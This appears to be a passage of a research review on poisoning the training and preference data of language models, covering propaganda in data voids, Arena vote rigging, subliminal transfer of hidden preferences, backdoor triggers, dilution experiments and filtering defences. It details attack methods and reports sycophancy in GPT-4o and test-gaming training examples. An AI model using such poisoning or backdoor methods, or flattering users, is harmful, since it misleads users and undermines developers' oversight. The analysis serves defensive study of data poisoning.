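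All 34 citations came from prompts based on NewsGuard's questions or on details that appeared only in Pravda stories. None came from the three prompts about well-known falsehoods that reputable outlets had debunked. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited these sites because they found little else on the subject, a gap called a data void, and not because the volume of the network's content had changed the models.

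However, the two explanations overlap. A planted article has to displace good ones on a well-covered subject, but it may be the only result on a subject with little coverage. Publishing millions of articles is one way to be first on thousands of obscure subjects. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to produce citations for all kinds of prompts, but a network that targets subjects with little coverage would produce the pattern they found. Their results are evidence against the stronger claim that the volume of articles has changed answers on well-covered subjects.

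Two audits from 2026 found more repetition than Alyukov and colleagues did. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes one by the think tank Demos, which examined claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. The other, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), deliberately used subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream media do not.

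| Audit | Systems tested | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | – | 33% repeated a false claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Four chatbots | 416 | 5% supported a false claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Five models | 3,000 | About 17% supported or amplified a claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 128 | 70% repeated a claim, about 20% as true |
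| GDI, October 2026 | Mistral Large | 128 | 71% repeated a claim, about 34% as true |

The differences are weak evidence of whether chatbots are getting better or worse, because the audits used different questions and definitions of failure. For preference data, the share of answers that present a false claim as true matters most, because an AI judge that reads a false page but treats it as doubtful may still choose the right answer.

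GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's search. Without the blocklist, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it for only one. But about as many answers agreed with the claim in both cases (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the same claims may well have reached Claude through other sites. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the results that supported Russian propaganda, because such material also appears in mainstream outlets.

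A single web page, without a network of sites behind it, can supply chatbots' answers on a topic that little else covers. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. The journalist made up the whole ranking and put their own name first. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite Schneier's title, the speed suggests that the chatbots found the page through web search rather than training. But a developer who collected search results that day to build preference examples could have saved the page, and the false claim would then have stayed in the data even if the page was later removed.

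### Propaganda that has reached training data

To find out whether such sites also reach training data, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 had been in one monthly crawl of about 2 billion pages, they would have made up only 0.002% of it. DFRLab expects that these pages will almost certainly skew future models. Such an effect seems more likely for subjects on which the archive holds little else.

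DFRLab could not yet test this on the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles appeared. The researchers instead gave it the opening sentences of older texts. It completed one of them, a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times that year.

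The model failed to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archived pages don't always reach a model, but the evidence is weak because a model can learn from a text without memorising it. The RT result shows that Llama had trained on the article, but a model that can continue a propaganda article may still reject its claims when a user asks about them.

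Technical problems keep the text of some propaganda sites out of training data. Many pages in Glassbridge, a network that spreads Chinese state media, load their text with a script that Common Crawl doesn't run, so it stored those pages empty. Some developers also remove known propaganda sites. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered out domains under EU sanctions, including those of the Pravda network.

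The strongest evidence that published propaganda can change a model's slant comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with CulturaX, an open training dataset. The articles shared long passages with 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language part. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have missed most of them.

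The researchers then gave Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on these texts, followed by standard English-language post-training. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave Chinese answers about China's leaders and institutions that were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect. Post-training therefore didn't remove the slant, although the experiment doesn't show how well preference training aimed at political balance would have worked.

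Commercial models show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues found that annotators in blind comparisons rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China than the English-language one 75.3% of the time. Propaganda is one possible reason, but other Chinese writing may also be more favourable. The researchers acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive alone, and they believe the influence has so far been unintentional. A state also has an advantage over an ordinary attacker, because censorship removes critical texts that would counteract the state's own.

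### Campaigns to damage AI models

Some campaigns openly aim to poison training data. Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links that lead AI crlawlers to an endless supply of faulty code. The campaign says it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and its anonymous organisers reportedly work for major American AI companies (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Landymore leaves open how many sites would join and whether developers could easily filter out the code. No model is known to have changed because of the campaign.

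According to *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, experiments that Anthropic published in October 2025 inspired the organisers. In those experiments, as few as 250 documents planted a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, making them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. That result doesn't show that a few hundred faulty programs would make a model worse at coding in general. To affect preference examples, the faults would also have to appear in candidate answers and escape both human raters and automatic tests.

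Other activists post invented stories on Reddit. In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's AI search feature stated that US President Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President JD Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, traces the error partly to a Reddit group that had been spreading a story about Vance's death and partly to the AI system drawing false connections between sources. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that one such group had 46,000 followers in August, seven months after it began.

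The rabies story affected a search answer, not a trained model. The Stanford dataset predates these groups, but their members have reason to upvote each other's inventions, so a developer who collected new comparisons from all of Reddit could end up with some of these jokes as chosen answers.

### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

A high rank on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is good publicity, so companies have an incentive to rig its votes. The site's operators have released some conversations and votes as preference data, so false votes could affect training as well as the ranking.

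In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated vote rigging on about 1.7 million past votes rather than on the live site. The obvious method is to vote for one's own model whenever it appears. With 190 models on the site and two in each comparison, a model appears in only about 2/190, or 1%, of comparisons, so gaining a single place in the ranking this way can take more than 10,000 comparisons.

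Min and colleagues found a faster method that uses every comparison. The site fits one Bradley-Terry score per model to all the votes, so any result can affect the order. Suppose the attacker's model ranks just below model B. When B is compared with model C, a vote for C lowers B's score and may let the attacker's model overtake B without appearing in the comparison. The attacker must first identify the anonymous models, which the researchers did with a classifier trained to tell their answers apart. In the simulations, hundreds of votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

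The effect on training data would probably be smaller. If 1,000 of 1.7 million votes were false and the operators released a random sample of 100,000, the sample would contain about 59 false votes (0.06%). Votes that always favour one model could teach a reward model to prefer that model's style. Votes against its rivals would favour many different models and so leave a less consistent pattern. An attacker who wanted to introduce a bias would do better to concentrate the votes on one subject, much as in the controlled voting experiments.

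Arena already looks for unusual voting patterns and discards votes when an answer reveals which model wrote it. Min and colleagues told Arena's operators about the risk of vote rigging in September 2024. Their simulations show that rigging is feasible but don't show that anyone has done it. They also didn't train a model on the altered votes.

### How user feedback made GPT-4o more sycophantic

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and no attacker was involved.

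OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, so a new one can weaken the influence of the others. In an invented example, the total reward is

r = (1 − w) · primary reward + w · user feedback

A frank answer scores 1 on the primary reward and 0 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the primary reward and 0.7 on user feedback. If user feedback has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the frank answer wins by 0.80 to 0.62 at w = 0.2, but the flattering answer wins by 0.64 to 0.60 at w = 0.4. The primary reward still favours the frank answer at w = 0.4, but user feedback outweighs it.

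OpenAI believes something similar happened, with the update weakening the influence of the primary reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. The company is cautious about the cause because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the votes contributed to the sycophancy, but not that they were its only cause.

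OpenAI's checks failed to stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the rollout on April 25, changed the model's instructions late on April 27, and began restoring the old version the next day.

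Many sincere users supported the change, as was the case when hearts made Meta's chatbot more effusive. A planted slant would lack that support, but it would also be harder to notice. Flattery appeared in conversations on all kinds of subjects, and users quickly complained, whereas a preference for one brand might appear in only one conversation in ten thousand.

### Why a real attack could go unreported

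None of these cases involves a company that supplies human feedback, although people working for such companies write and label many preference examples. An intruder who could edit such a company's files would control the finished dataset. A data breach alone wouldn't prove poisoning, since most intruders want to copy files, not alter them. Careless work can also be mistaken for poisoning, because a worker who clicks at random can leave errors similar to those of a worker who is paid to flip labels.

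Checking for past attacks requires an untouched copy of the data for comparison. Carlini and colleagues had one when they checked whether anyone had already used expired domains to poison the image dataset CC3M. They searched for domains that had changed both owner and images, and found only one, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They also found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M. Preference data seldom allows such a check, because a false vote has no original version to compare it with and a clean-label pair contains no error to find.

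Outsiders can't examine most of the preference data behind commercial models, so they would have to infer an attack from a model's answers. Even OpenAI, which had all the data and knew what it had changed, could say only that user feedback had probably contributed to the sycophancy. A company that found poisoned examples might remove them quietly, and an attack that failed would leave nothing for users to notice.

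A small calculation shows how little an absence of reports would prove. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that at least one attack on preference data has taken place, and a 10% chance that such an attack would have become public. If a thorough search then found no report, the estimate should fall only to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

If 90% of attacks became public, it would fall to about 9%. Attacks that spoil a whole model may be closer to the second case, but attacks that slant its answers on one narrow subject are probably closer to the first.

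## Tests of filters, dilution and other defences on training data

A developer who can't tell whether anyone has attacked a dataset can still filter it, mix it with safer data, or test the finished model. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on models fine-tuned on example answers and rarely on models trained on preference pairs. The results depend heavily on the attack and on what the defender knew about it.

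### Four ways to look for poison

Anomaly detectors flag examples that differ from the rest, often by comparing their embeddings. Word-frequency checks compare the suspect data with a reference dataset and calculate a ratio for each word:

ratio = frequency in the suspect data / frequency in the reference data

A word-frequency filter compares how often each word appears in the suspect data and in the reference data. If a word makes up 0.5% of the suspect data but 0.01% of the reference data, its ratio is 50, and the filter removes every example that contains it. An AI judge instead removes examples that look malicious. Paraphrasing keeps every example but uses another model to rewrite the answers, which may destroy whatever the attacker hid in the wording.

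In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested these defences with two kinds of defender. The first suspects poisoning but has no details. The second knows how the attack works and what it promotes, which a real developer would almost never know. The table shows the share of poisoned examples that two of the filters caught.

| Poisoned data | Defender knows the attack? | Word-frequency check | AI judge |
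|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with a rare trigger word | No | 100% | 100% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Examples about Israeli dishes | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | No | 4% to 5% | 0.1% to 1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | Yes | 4% to 5% | 1.4% to 5.8% |

An informed judge can catch quite subtle attacks. In another test, the poisoned examples hid the answers to multiple-choice questions in flower names. A judge that had this code found all 1,035 poisoned examples and flagged no clean ones. On Phantom Transfer, by contrast, the filters flagged about as many examples as they wrongly flag in clean data.

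### How ordinary answers can carry a preference

Phantom Transfer builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, its answer is sometimes cats.

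One proposed explanation is that a model can't raise the probability of some tokens without also raising that of unrelated ones. A student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers would then pick up part of the preference behind them.

Subliminal learning is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. When they used Qwen's standard opening instruction in both training and testing, the student named wolves in up to 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. When they left the instruction out of the test, the share was only 13%. With an instruction that named ChatGPT instead, the share reached up to 98%, and the effect again largely disappeared without the instruction. The effect also depended on how many weights LoRA added, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Subliminal learning also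 usually fails when the teacher and student are different models, so an outsider would have to know which model the developer is training.

Draganov and colleagues removed that last obstacle by replacing the numbers with ordinary answers. They told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer about 52,000 everyday requests as briefly as possible. They then deleted every answer that matched any of a long list of related words or in which an AI judge found any trace of the preference. The remaining answers, such as the formula for converting temperatures, looked like a dataset for teaching brevity.

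Four student models trained on answers from the teacher Gemma-3 named the target as their favourite 51% of the time on average. Models trained on clean data almost never did. The researchers suspect that models learn similar associations between subtle wording and certain subjects during pretraining, so a student can learn the preference even if it is a different model from the teacher. Open-ended requests, which leave more room for such wording, transmitted the preference better than requests with one right answer.

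The next table shows the average success rate after each of the main defences.

| Defence | Defender without details | Defender who knows the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency check | 52% | 53% |
| AI judge | 53% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 36% | – |
| Removing 10% of examples at random | 56% | – |

Draganov and colleagues say the attack survived 11 defences, including random removal, which they used as a control. The success rate was slightly higher with random removal than with no defence, so differences of about five points are probably noise. Paraphrasing had a larger effect, reducing the attack's success by almost a third, but it didn't stop the attack, perhaps because a good paraphrase keeps much of the original tone. For example, in the pro-British data, a reply to someone whose pet had died began "Oh, love, how dreadful", and the paraphrase began "Oh, dear, that's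 awful".

The other five defences were four anomaly detectors and a classifier trained on real examples of the poison. After the classifier filtered the data, the pro-Stalin attack stopped working, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time. After filtering by the anomaly detectors, attacks succeeded 30% to 82% of the time.

However, the filters were at a disadvantage in these tests because every example in the main datasets came from the biased teacher. Even after a filter removed 6% of such a dataset, all the remaining examples would be poisoned. Anomaly detectors were at a greater disadvantage, since they look for an unusual minority and these datasets had no clean majority to compare it with. The results are good evidence that the filters couldn't recognise the poison, but an attacker who controls a few web pages or accounts wouldn't supply a whole dataset. The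 researchers also didn't test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

### Filters when most of the data is clean

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested a more realistic mixture of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones. The attacker contributes to a crowdsourced dataset and wants the trained model to reveal other contributors' questions. The poisoned examples contain nothing false or harmful. They ask for a question on a topic, such as matrices, and give a suitable question as the answer.

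Two numbers describe such a filter. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The best filter, an anomaly detector that read only the answers, had a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388, for an F1 of 0.378. It missed about 61% of the poisoned examples. In separate tests, 50 poisoned examples were enough to more than triple the rate at which some models revealed questions almost word for word. The researchers also gave the filter an advantage by setting it to flag 2% of examples, the true share of poison, which a real developer would not know.

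An AI judge that checked each example for quality and safety did much worse. Only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, a slightly lower share than random flagging would give. It missed poisoned examples because they were good by the standards it checked. In five of the ten combinations of filter and text, the filter found no poisoned examples.

In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) hid poison in reasoning, the working that a model writes before its final answer. They altered ten examples in a dataset of 1,000. Each kept its original chemistry problem and correct answer, but the reasoning now recommended an invented textbook. The trained model recommended the book in 79% of answers to requests for chemistry study materials. When the reasoning for the same chemistry problems recommended a VPN service instead, the trained model recommended that service in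 69% of answers about online privacy. Training on the poisoned data also improved the model's scores on mathematics and science tests, so a developer would have reason to keep the data.

A perplexity filter set to catch 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones. An AI judge that rated the consistency of the reasoning caught 41% of the crudely altered examples but 18% of those that another language model had blended in. It also wrongly flagged 14% of clean examples. At those rates, filtering the dataset of 1,000 would remove about two of the ten blended examples and 139 clean ones. The judge was given no details of the attack. One told to look for book recommendations would probably do far better, but a defender may not know what to look for, because an attacker can promote almost anything.

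### Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

If filters miss most of the poison, a developer might try diluting it with clean data. The results of three experiments seem to conflict on whether this works.

The most widely cited test of dilution is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which inspired the organisers of Poison Fountain. A backdoor that made models output gibberish needed about the same number of poisoned documents in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on proportionally more text. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

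The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to implant the backdoor.

Draganov and colleagues found that the share of poisoned answers matters, rather than the number. Two datasets in which 40% of the answers were poisoned produced about equally strong preferences, although one had 2,000 poisoned answers and the other had 4,000.

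In a third experiment, adding clean data strengthened the poisoning. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They trained a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word. The copy never answered Michael in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect.

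Diluting examples of misconduct with clean data also strengthened their effect. Clarke and colleagues used examples in which a model games the test it is meant to pass, each with an instruction that only passing matters. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced 80% of the examples with clean answers to similar tasks, the figure rose to 15.7%. A developer who tested a supplier's data alone could therefore miss an effect that appears only when that data is mixed with other data.

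Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression with two features, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). The two always appear together in the poisoned data, so either could explain the German. The task is the larger feature, and attributing the German to it requires a smaller change to the model. A chat with Michael doesn't involve continuing numbers, so the model answers in English. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which makes the name the better explanation.

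In this regression, the share of the trait that appears when Michael chats with the model is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives the following results:

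| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Clean task | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | The same (q = 1) | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | Unrelated (q = 0) | 3% |
| 100 | 100,000 | The same (q = 1) | 6% |

The experiments had broadly consistent results. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the model stopped answering in German. With 100,000 clean lists, it needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor.

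The same regression can account for all three findings. With plenty of similar clean data, the last term almost vanishes and L approaches 1 / (1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This matches the result of Souly and colleagues, whose trigger appeared in no clean document. In their fine-tuning tests, every poisoned example came with a refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger, which provided the necessary contrast.

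The main Phantom Transfer attack has no trigger, so only the task feature remains. The best fit is then

strength = n_p / (n_p + n_c + a)

With a = 50, this gives 0.396 for 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers, and 0.398 for 4,000 and 6,000. Every clean answer now counts against the planted preference, so the poisoned share, 40% in both cases, determines the outcome. This calculation extends the regression beyond the tests it was designed for, but it fits the earlier finding that clean data helps when it is relevant to the target.

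The regression is only a rough guide. Clarke and colleagues note that it doesn't explain why 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data could teach Gemma-3-4b to answer in German. They also found that adding clean data weakened the backdoor again once most training batches contained no poisoned example. They tested only two small models and a small image classifier. Unlike Nief and colleagues, they found that a hidden trait could pass to a student when they trained all the weights, although it usually faded with further training.

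These results strengthen the case for adding honest examples about the subject at risk, such as a particular politician. Honest examples about other politicians might even help a model link a slant to the targeted politician's name.

### Clean training and audits after the attack

Developers usually train a model further after each stage, which might remove the effects of earlier poison. In Souly and colleagues' tests, more clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. When Chaudhari and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned model for three more passes through new, clean reasoning data, their attack's success rate fell only from 81% to 80%.

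They also tried clean preference training, using DPO on 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. The table shows the results for a poisoned model with 3 billion parameters.

| Stage | Attack success | Score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 60% | 63.8% |
| After one pass | 56% | 61.8% |
| After two passes | 51% | 51.2% |

The second pass reduced the attack's success by five points but lowered the model's mathematics score by more than ten, so DPO may simply have made the model worse overall. The preference pairs were about mathematics and did not specifically penalise promoting a product. Pairs that penalise unrequested recommendations might work much better, but the researchers didn't try them.

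The last chance to catch an attack is to examine the finished model. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models four questions, including what their favourite thing was and who they were loyal to. GPT-5 then judged from the answers whether something was wrong with the model. The researchers compared the ordinary attack, which promotes Reagan, with a backdoor that promotes Catholicism only when the prompt is about Reagan. The table shows how often GPT-5 flagged each model.

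| Model | Ordinary attack | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, not poisoned | 30% | 10% |

Direct questions detected the ordinary attack in every test, but they also wrongly flagged the clean model in 30% of tests. They rarely revealed the attacker's goal. GPT-5 mentioned Reagan in 40% of its explanations for GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma-3 and none for the other two. The questions mostly missed the backdoor because none of them mentioned its trigger.

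Petri, a more elaborate audit, did no better. In it, one language model questions the suspect model at length, and another scores the conversation from 0 to 10 for how much attention the suspect model needs. Under Petri's standard instructions, the models subjected to the ordinary attack scored between 6.2 and 7.8, and the clean model scored 6.4. A developer could ask about the right subject directly, but would first have to guess it from among thousands of brands, politicians and causes.

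### What may carry over to preference pairs

Hidden signals can also pass through preference data, even when every pair is genuine. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tests a method called logit-linear selection, which Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced earlier that year. The attacker writes nothing and flips no labels, but chooses which existing pairs to publish. For each pair, a teacher model supplies the weight

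w = log[p(y_w | x, s) / p(y_l | x, s)] − log[p(y_w | x) / p(y_l | x)]

where p is the probability that the teacher gives an answer and s is an instruction to show a certain trait, such as sycophancy. Suppose the teacher finds the chosen answer twice as likely as the rejected one without the instruction and four times as likely with it. Then w = log 4 − log 2 ≈ 0.69, which means that the pair slightly favours the trait.

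The researchers used these weights to select 25,000 of 740,000 public preference pairs. DPO on the selected pairs made every student model more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the trait, than DPO on a random selection did. The effect also transferred between different models. A filter that checks one pair at a time would not detect the attack, because each pair is ordinary and keeps its original label. The attack requires control over which pairs the developer receives, so a dataset's publisher could carry it out more easily than someone who writes forum comments.

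The paper's own defence, SALVE, analyses the dataset as a whole and uses text optimisation to describe its hidden effect. It detected the planted traits in the selected preference data. This is a rare test of a detector on manipulated pairs, but the attacker had selected the entire training set. A few hundred selected pairs in a larger dataset might be harder to detect, although they would also have less effect.

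Paraphrasing might work better on preference pairs than on single answers. If one model rewrites both answers in its own style, differences in wording that favoured the chosen answer should shrink, but a visible slant, such as praise for a product, would remain. Rewriting could also change which answer is better, so a developer would need to check the labels again.

The results on dilution carry over less directly. Suppose k is 1 if an answer contains the planted trait and 0 otherwise, and t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger. A reward model could give the trait a general bonus u and an extra bonus v when the trigger is present:

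r = u · k + v · k · t

If neither answer in a clean pair contains the trait, both score zero on this formula and the pair provides no information about u or v. In fine-tuning, every clean example without the trait counts as evidence against it, but in preference training the evidence comes only from pairs in which one answer has the trait and the other doesn't. A million clean pairs that never mention a brand would therefore not dilute a planted preference for it, nor would they supply the contrast that strengthened the backdoors of Clarke and colleagues. If the developer also fine-tunes the model on the chosen answers, the clean ones could dilute the preference or supply that contrast.

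## Audits of preference data and records of where it came from

Audits of public preference data have found many wrong and inconsistent labels. The audits below show how much ordinary error could conceal an attack, though none of them reports one.

### Errors in real preference data

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked whether individual annotators give consistent scores, using two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people rate chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is. The researchers found 683 cases in PRISM where one person had scored nearly the same material twice. In 20% of those cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points.

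The corresponding figure for PluriHarms was 36%, but it overstates the problem because four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in how harmful they were. For the three pairs with the same meaning, 17% of the repeated scores differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half did. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether the filtered scores would train a better reward model.

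Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data also contains errors. For *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people rechecked 100 randomly chosen pairs and judged 13 labels wrong and 18 pairs tied. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%.

Some errors in UltraFeedback came from the scoring. The data company Argilla sorted the examples by score and read those at the top. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, many chosen answers had the highest score, 10, even though the written critique condemned them. Argilla traced the problem to about 2,000 examples. It then ranked the answers by their average ratings for separate qualities instead of the overall score, which changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts,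 so most of these changes must come from the new ranking method rather than the 2,000 errors.

Changing so many labels had little effect on benchmarks. Argilla trained a model on the new version of the dataset, using the same recipe that had produced Zephyr-7B from the old one. The MT-Bench score went from 7.34 to 7.30, and the AlpacaEval win rate from 90.6% to 91.4%. A developer who watched only these scores would not have noticed changes to half the chosen answers, let alone to a few hundred.

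Other disagreements are harder to classify as errors. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels in five open datasets with the scores of a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the reward model preferred the chosen answer in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the remaining pairs have nearly identical answers, and in others the reward model may be wrong.

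A label can also follow its instructions correctly and still train a model toward the wrong behaviour. *PKU-SafeRLHF* marks the safer of two answers, even if both are harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 of these pairs, and the model rated 82% of the chosen answers unsafe. *Helpful or Safe?* describes a related problem in UltraFeedback, which rates four qualities separately. A popular version combines the four ratings into one verdict, so the label has to favour one value when helpfulness and safety conflict.

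### Why ordinary error hides deliberate error

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, cite error rates above 20% for many preference datasets. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, spread over 10,000 narrow topics with ten pairs each, and every label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least six of the ten labels on a topic are wrong is

Σ C(10, k) · 0.2^k · 0.8^(10 − k), for k from 6 to 10, ≈ 0.64%

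where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of ten. About 64 topics would therefore favour the wrong answer without any attack. An attacker who reversed one more topic would add a 65th, and an auditor who found it would have no reason to think it was different from the rest. Real errors tend to cluster, because annotators share biases, so the number of innocent reversals could be higher.

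The same arithmetic makes an attack on a larger topic easier to spot. If a topic has 200 pairs, ordinary errors at this rate would almost never make most of the labels wrong. An auditor who checks that topic should therefore notice if the labels have been reversed, but has to know which topic to check.

Checks designed for careless annotators can miss deliberate ones. Liu and colleagues model a careless annotator as someone who sometimes chooses at random:

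P(first answer chosen) = (1 − c) · p + c/2

Since preferences have no single correct label, Liu and colleagues propose checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves. This should expose someone who guesses, but an attacker who always favours the same brand would pass. Removing inconsistent annotators could even help the attacker. If five of 100 annotators are attackers and the developer removes the 50 least consistent people, all of them honest, the attackers' share doubles from 5% to 10%.

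### Estimating the effect of one pair

A developer can examine how each preference pair affects the model instead of checking whether its label is wrong. The direct method is to remove the pair, retrain the model and compare the results, but doing this for 100,000 pairs would take 100,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the same change from a single trained model.

The developer first chooses a behaviour and collects a few trusted pairs that test it, called the validation set. If the worry is that the reward model favours long answers, each trusted pair might have a short, helpful answer as the chosen one. The next step is to calculate g_val, the gradient of the loss on these pairs, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the behaviour. For every training pair i, the developer also calculates the gradient g_i of its own loss. The influence of pair i is

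I_i = −g_val · H⁻¹ g_i

where H, the Hessian matrix, describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights change. Dividing by it accounts for how strongly the rest of the data resists a change in each direction. If there are n training pairs, removing pair i should change the validation loss by about −I_i / n. A positive influence therefore marks a pair that makes the chosen behaviour worse, and the developer ranks the pairs from the most harmful down.

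The earlier example of ten comparisons and five planted ones shows the calculation. Answer A has seven wins and answer B has eight. The reward model has a single weight, which is A's lead over B, and the validation set is one trusted pair in which A wins.

- The gradient on the trusted pair is g_val = −8/15.
- The gradient on a pair that B won is g_i = 7/15.
- The curvature is H = (7/15) · (8/15).

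The influence of each pair that B won is therefore exactly 1, and removing one should reduce the validation loss by 1/15, or 0.067. Retraining on the other 14 pairs would actually reduce it by 0.069. But B's five planted wins and three honest wins all have the same influence, so the method can find pairs that push the model in an unwanted direction but cannot distinguish the planted ones from the honest ones.

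In a language model, H is far too large to calculate directly. Min and colleagues use an approximation that needs only products of gradients, and they compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. With 100,000 pairs, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation another 92 seconds. The same approximation without compression took 28.8 hours. Testing another behaviour therefore takes little time once the compressed gradients are stored.

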